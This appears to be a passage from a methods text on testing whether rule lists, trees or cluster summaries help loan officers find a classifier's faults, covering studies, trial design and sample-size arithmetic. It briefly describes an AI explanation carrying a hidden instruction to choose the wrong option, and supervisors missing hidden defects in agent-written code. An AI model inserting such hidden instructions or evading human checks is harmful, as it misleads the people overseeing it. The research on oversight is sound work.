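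### Fraud analysts

The best-known test on a real task began with *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021). Three professional fraud analysts reviewed online purchases that a company's model was unsure about. They worked first from the purchase data alone, then with the model's risk score added, and finally with an explanation listing the six features that most influenced the score.

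The analysts were right 62% of the time with the data alone, 51% with the score, and 57% to 60% with the score and an explanation, depending on the method that produced the explanation. Explanations therefore seemed to restore most of the accuracy lost when analysts saw the score, but the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same analysts and made it more like their job. The new sample had the real fraud rate of 15%, whereas half of the purchases in Jesus and colleagues' sample were fraudulent. Analysts could now pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague. The main measure was the share of possible revenue lost through wrong decisions, with an approved fraud counted as a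 loss of three times the purchase price and a blocked legitimate purchase as 0.8 times the price.

Amarasinghe and colleagues also added two kinds of fake explanation. One listed random features, and the other listed irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. The analysts reviewed 500 purchases under each condition:

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Time per decision |
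|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 79 seconds |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 51 seconds |
| Also a real explanation (three methods) | 9.7% to 11.6% | 80.9% to 83.2% | 38.4% to 40.5% | 58 to 67 seconds |
| Also random features | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 56 seconds |
| Also irrelevant features | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 62 seconds |

This time the score raised accuracy instead of lowering it. Real explanations slowed the analysts down without improving their decisions, and fake explanations did about as well as real ones. Yet the analysts said they were sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions with real explanations, compared with 24% with the score alone.

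As in the running example, accuracy is a poor measure because one class is rare. An analyst who approved everything would score 85%, higher than any row in the table. The explanation method with the highest accuracy (83.2%) also had the largest revenue loss (11.6%).

The study does not establish whether explanations did harm. Analysts caught 9 to 11 percentage points less fraud with real explanations than with the score alone. But 500 purchases at a 15% fraud rate include only about 75 frauds, so a comparison of two conditions could reliably detect only differences of about 23 points or more. The order of the conditions was also fixed, so the analysts may have learned to ignore explanations before they reached the fake ones. And because only three analysts took part, the results are weak evidence of how other analysts would do.

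Although neither study compared rules, trees or clusters, both are useful for choosing a format because they show how much the conclusion changed when the researchers changed the fraud rate, the options and the measure of success.

### Doctors

Medical studies have tested explanations on more professionals, with mixed results. In the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, only eight studies, or 15.7%, had a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when the AI also highlighted parts of the scan. The gain from adding highlights was too small to distinguish from chance.

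Two studies of melanoma diagnosis reached different conclusions about whether explanations improve accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, an AI's predictions raised clinicians' average accuracy from 66.2% to 72.3%. Adding explanations increased their trust and confidence but not their accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%, but only 34 did better, while 22 did the same and 20 did worse. A bank that adopted a format because of a similar average gain could make a quarter of its loan officers less accurate, so a trial should report individual results as well as averages.

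These gains are all below three percentage points, far too small for most trials to detect. Differences between formats could be larger when people search for faults, because one summary may show a fault that another leaves out.

### Designing a trial of rules, trees and clusters

Suppose a bank wants to know which format best helps its loan officers find and correct a classifier's mistakes. The trial should use a task from the officers' job, so they search past applications for groups of people whom the classifier treats wrongly and propose corrections.

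The team running the trial needs faults it already knows about. It can find real ones through audits, complaints and labelled cases that the classifier didn't train on. It can also plant faults by changing the training labels for a chosen group, such as self-employed applicants under 30, and retraining the classifier. It should then test the classifier on new cases to confirm that it gets this group wrong.

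Real faults show what the classifier's mistakes are like, but the team may not know all of them. It knows exactly where the planted faults are, but its choice of which faults to plant can favour one format. A group defined by two conditions is easy to express as a rule, whereas a group of people who are alike in ten small ways is more likely to appear as a cluster. The team should plant faults in both kinds of group, and report the results for real and planted faults separately. Twenty faults would be a lot for one classifier, so the team could plant five in each of four classifiers.

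The team then builds a rule list, a tree and a cluster summary for each classifier. The three explanations should have equal fidelity, measured separately for approvals and refusals, and take about the same time to read. The team can measure reading times with a few officers who aren't in the trial. It may not be able to match both fidelity and reading time, because a cluster summary often needs many more rows to reach the same fidelity. In that case, the team should keep reading time equal, since officers' time is the limited resource, and report the difference in fidelity.

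All three summaries should give the same extra information, such as how many applicants each rule, leaf or cluster covers. The team also has to decide whether to include prototypes in all three or only in the cluster summary, since prototypes alone could explain a difference in results between the formats.

Before anyone reads the summaries, the team should record which faults each one shows. An officer can miss a fault because the summary omits it or because they misread the summary, and these problems have different remedies. The team shouldn't add missing faults by hand, because a format's omissions are part of its performance.

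The team assigns officers at random to five groups. Everyone can look up any application and see the classifier's answer. In addition:

- three groups each get one format, which they use for all four classifiers
- one group gets no explanation
- one group gets raw cases only, which are randomly chosen applications with the classifier's answers, as many as an officer can read in the time that others spend on a summary.

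The group with raw cases matters because random cases take almost no effort to provide. If officers find as many faults by reading them as by reading a summary, the bank doesn't need the summary. Each officer should see the classifiers in a random order, so that practice doesn't favour any of them.

A team with enough officers could add a group that gets a summary of the wrong classifier, to see whether simply having a summary makes people more careful. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a similar check, in which clinicians saw faulty explanations in ten cases without being warned. Such a test should use only past cases, and the team should tell participants about it afterwards.

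The trial needs five outcomes:

| Outcome | How to measure it |
|---|---|
| Faults found | Share of the 20 known faults that the officer describes correctly, according to a judge who doesn't know which format they used |
| False alarms | Reported groups on which the classifier does no worse than usual, tested on fresh cases |
| Time | Total minutes, including reading the summary |
| Quality after correction | Cost of the classifier's errors on fresh cases after retraining with the officer's corrections, both inside and outside the faulty groups |
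| Reliance | On new applications, how often the officer accepts the classifier's wrong answers and how often they reject its right ones |

If the test doesn't count false alarms, the officer who reports the most groups will look best. Suppose one officer reports 30 groups, of which 15 are real faults, and another reports 12, of which 10 are real. The first finds 5 more faults but also sends colleagues to investigate 15 groups where nothing is wrong, compared with 2 for the second.

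The team should decide in advance how much worse than usual the classifier must do on a group before that counts as a fault. The team also needs written criteria for which cases match an officer's description. Johnson and colleagues published the criteria they wrote for their images so that others could check their decisions.

To measure reliance, the team must count both the wrong answers that officers accept and the correct answers that they reject. An officer who rejects every answer never accepts a wrong one, but gains nothing from the classifier.

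### How many people the trial needs

The main comparison is the share of faults found. Suppose officers with one format find 50% of the faults, and the bank would change formats for an increase to 65%. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting such a difference if it exists (the trial's power), and accepts a 5% chance of a false positive if it doesn't. If every judgement were independent, the number needed in each group would be:

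n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.575 × 0.425) + 0.84 × √(0.50 × 0.50 + 0.65 × 0.35)]² / 0.15² ≈ 170

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% false-positive rate and the 0.84 to the 80% power. The 0.575 is the average of 50% and 65%, and the 0.15 is the difference between them.

A judgement here is one officer finding or missing one fault. Judgements by the same officer aren't independent, because an officer who is good at finding one fault is probably good at finding others. The within-person correlation measures this. It is 0 if finding one fault says nothing about finding the next, and 1 if each officer finds either all the faults or none. With 20 faults per officer and a correlation of 0.2, the required number of judgements grows by this factor:

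1 + (20 − 1) × 0.2 = 4.8

The team therefore needs 170 × 4.8 = 816 judgements per group, or about 41 officers.

The three formats require three comparisons: rules with trees, rules with clusters, and trees with clusters. To keep the overall chance of a false positive at or below 5%, the team can divide 5% by three and test each comparison at 1.67%. This changes the 1.96 in the formula to 2.39 and raises the requirement to about 55 officers per group. The three formats then need about 165 officers, or 275 with the two other groups.

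The 0.2 is an assumption, and it matters a great deal:

| Within-person correlation | Officers per group, one comparison | Officers per group, three comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 33 |
| 0.2 | 41 | 55 |
| 0.4 | 74 | 98 |

A pilot study can give a rough estimate of the correlation. Increasing the number of faults per officer from 20 to 40 hardly helps, since a single comparison at a correlation of 0.2 would still need 38 officers per group. Detecting a smaller difference, such as an increase from 50% to 60%, would require about 94 officers per group for one comparison.

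Large trials with specialists do happen, although few banks could spare 275 loan officers for one. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* reports an experiment that compared three forms of output from an AI system, with 101 radiologists making 20 assessments each.

All officers look for the same 20 faults, so one format could do better because its summaries happen to show a few of those faults clearly. The analysis should therefore allow for differences between faults as well as between people. Using more classifiers also makes the result apply more widely.

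### Unread explanations

People may not read a summary. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants answered, saw an AI's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then gave a final answer. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong option, and 87% of the participants shown that explanation missed the instruction. Overall, people spent less than five seconds on the AI's advice in 44.8% of cases.

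These participants weren't simply careless. The 283 people in the analysis were right 65.5% of the time on their own and 72.3% after seeing the AI's suggestion, and those who answered quickly did no worse than those who took longer. The hidden instruction was in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer. In general, people spent about half as long on the AI's advice when it agreed with them. That is reasonable on easy cases, but it means people are least likely to read an explanation when they and the AI have made the same mistake.

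People can spend longer reading an explanation without using it well. Participants spent the most time on text explanations, which were also the most persuasive. But when the AI disagreed with people who had no experience of AI, text explanations persuaded 77% of them to switch when the AI was right and 73% when it was wrong. Across all participants and formats, the figures were 48% and 34%.

An explanation can also distract people from the case. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that people given explanations looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they had to decide on. They liked the explanations but did not accept significantly more or fewer of the AI's suggestions.

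The team running the bank's trial should log how long each summary is on screen and which applications the officer opens. It should ask about the summary's content only at the end, because officers who expect a test will read more carefully than they would at work.

### Confidence without accuracy

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, measured confidence and accuracy at each step of a decision. They gave 27 people visual puzzles in which a panel was missing. Participants answered alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time after seeing an explanation:

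| | Alone | With the AI's answer | With an explanation too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Accuracy improved when people saw the AI's answer, but their confidence rose only when they saw the explanation, which did not make them more accurate. Part of the rise in confidence may come from looking at the same puzzle a third time. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* also found that clinicians became more confident over three stages, and it suggests repetition as a possible reason. A trial that gives each group only one format avoids this problem.

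Explanations don't always have this effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), average confidence was between 5.70 and 5.78 on a seven-point scale whether or not people saw an explanation. When Cohen and colleagues gave 80 other people logic questions in words, explanations written by a language model raised accuracy to 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the AI's answer. The explanations also raised the share of the AI's mistakes that people corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%. Explanations in words may help more with arguments in words than with visual patterns, because readers can check each step of an argument more easily than they can compare a description with a pattern.

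Neither activity nor confidence is a reliable sign of good supervision. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who supervised AI agents writing code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but often didn't produce the evidence that would have revealed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they caught varied widely. The bank should record officers' confidence, but it shouldn't measure success by that confidence or by the number of cases officers open.

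### Missing a classifier that has failed

A supervisor who finds individual faults may still not notice that a classifier has stopped working properly. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI to help them classify heart sounds and lowered its accuracy in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%.

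The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of them said unprompted that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly. Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's answer didn't help. In the last stage, physicians who did this were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Writing down an estimate first had helped people correct the apartment-price model, so this remedy doesn't work in every case.

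The study used one diagnostic skill and a far more abrupt failure than most classifiers would have, but it tested something that a search for faults does not. The bank could add a final session in which the classifier gradually gets worse, and record how many wrong answers officers accept before reporting a problem. Some groups could see an updated summary during this session and others the original, since an outdated summary might lead officers to think nothing has changed.

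Software should also monitor for this kind of failure, because a program that tracks error rates over thousands of decisions can detect a decline that no individual officer sees.

### Tedium over months

A one-afternoon trial can't show whether people will still pay attention in the third month. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors who supervised an AI learning assistant for a university statistics course. For three months, each tutor reviewed at least five student conversations a week and commented on the assistant's behaviour.

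The tutors found the work manageable but repetitive and boring. Their main complaint was that they couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. Faas and colleagues used the comments to adjust the assistant only once, in the ninth week. The tutors also disagreed about how the assistant should behave, and one noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and judged it the opposite way in another.

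The researchers changed the interface at the same time as they made that adjustment. The tutors most valued a filter that let them choose which conversations to review, and a page where they could share interesting ones. They still doubted whether their comments mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that no interface can make up for comments having no visible effect, or determine what the assistant ought to do.

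This was a small study of chat reviews, but supervising a classifier is also repetitive, and a summary that shows the same rules every week may add to the tedium. The bank should tell officers what counts as a mistake and show them what their corrections have changed. It should also test some officers again after two or three months of normal use, because a format that works best on the first day could lose its advantage once officers know it by heart and stop looking at it.

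### When a full trial is out of reach

A small team can start without any participants. It lists the faults it knows about, plants a few more, and checks which ones appear in each summary. If the rule list isolates 12 of 20 faults and the cluster summary isolates 3, the team has good reason to improve the clusters or drop them before recruiting anyone. The check doesn't show that people would notice those 12 faults.

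The next step is to watch about five of the intended users work with the remaining formats. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest giving experts part of their real task when the whole task would take too long. Watching five people can reveal that they all misread the same rule or don't understand what a prototype is for, but it can't establish which format is better.

To compare two formats with few people, the team can have everyone use both. Each officer uses one format on two classifiers and the other format on the other two. The team varies the order and which classifiers go with which format. Differences in skill between officers then largely cancel out, because the comparison is between each officer's own results. With ten faults per format and the same correlation of 0.2, the number of officers needed to detect an increase from 50% to 65% is:

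170 × (1 − 0.2) / 10 ≈ 14

That is 14 officers in total, compared with 82 in two separate groups. The calculation assumes that using one format doesn't affect how people use the other, and that every officer benefits equally from the better one. If some officers do better with trees and others with lists, the team needs more people and might do better to offer both formats.

A team that can't run an experiment can still test supervision during normal work. Neely suggests mixing known errors into the cases that people review and measuring how many they catch. A loan officer who gets two such cases a day will see 30 in 15 working days. If the officer catches 15 of them, the officer's true catch rate is probably between about 33% and 67%. That range is too wide to rank formats, but it does show that the officer misses many errors.

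Officers should know that the bank plants errors, but not in which cases, and software must remove the errors before they affect a customer. The bank can keep the test running and compare the share of planted errors that officers catch before it introduces a summary, just after, and several months later. If it introduces the summary in one branch first, it can also check whether the catch rate changed in the other branches at the same time, which would suggest another cause.
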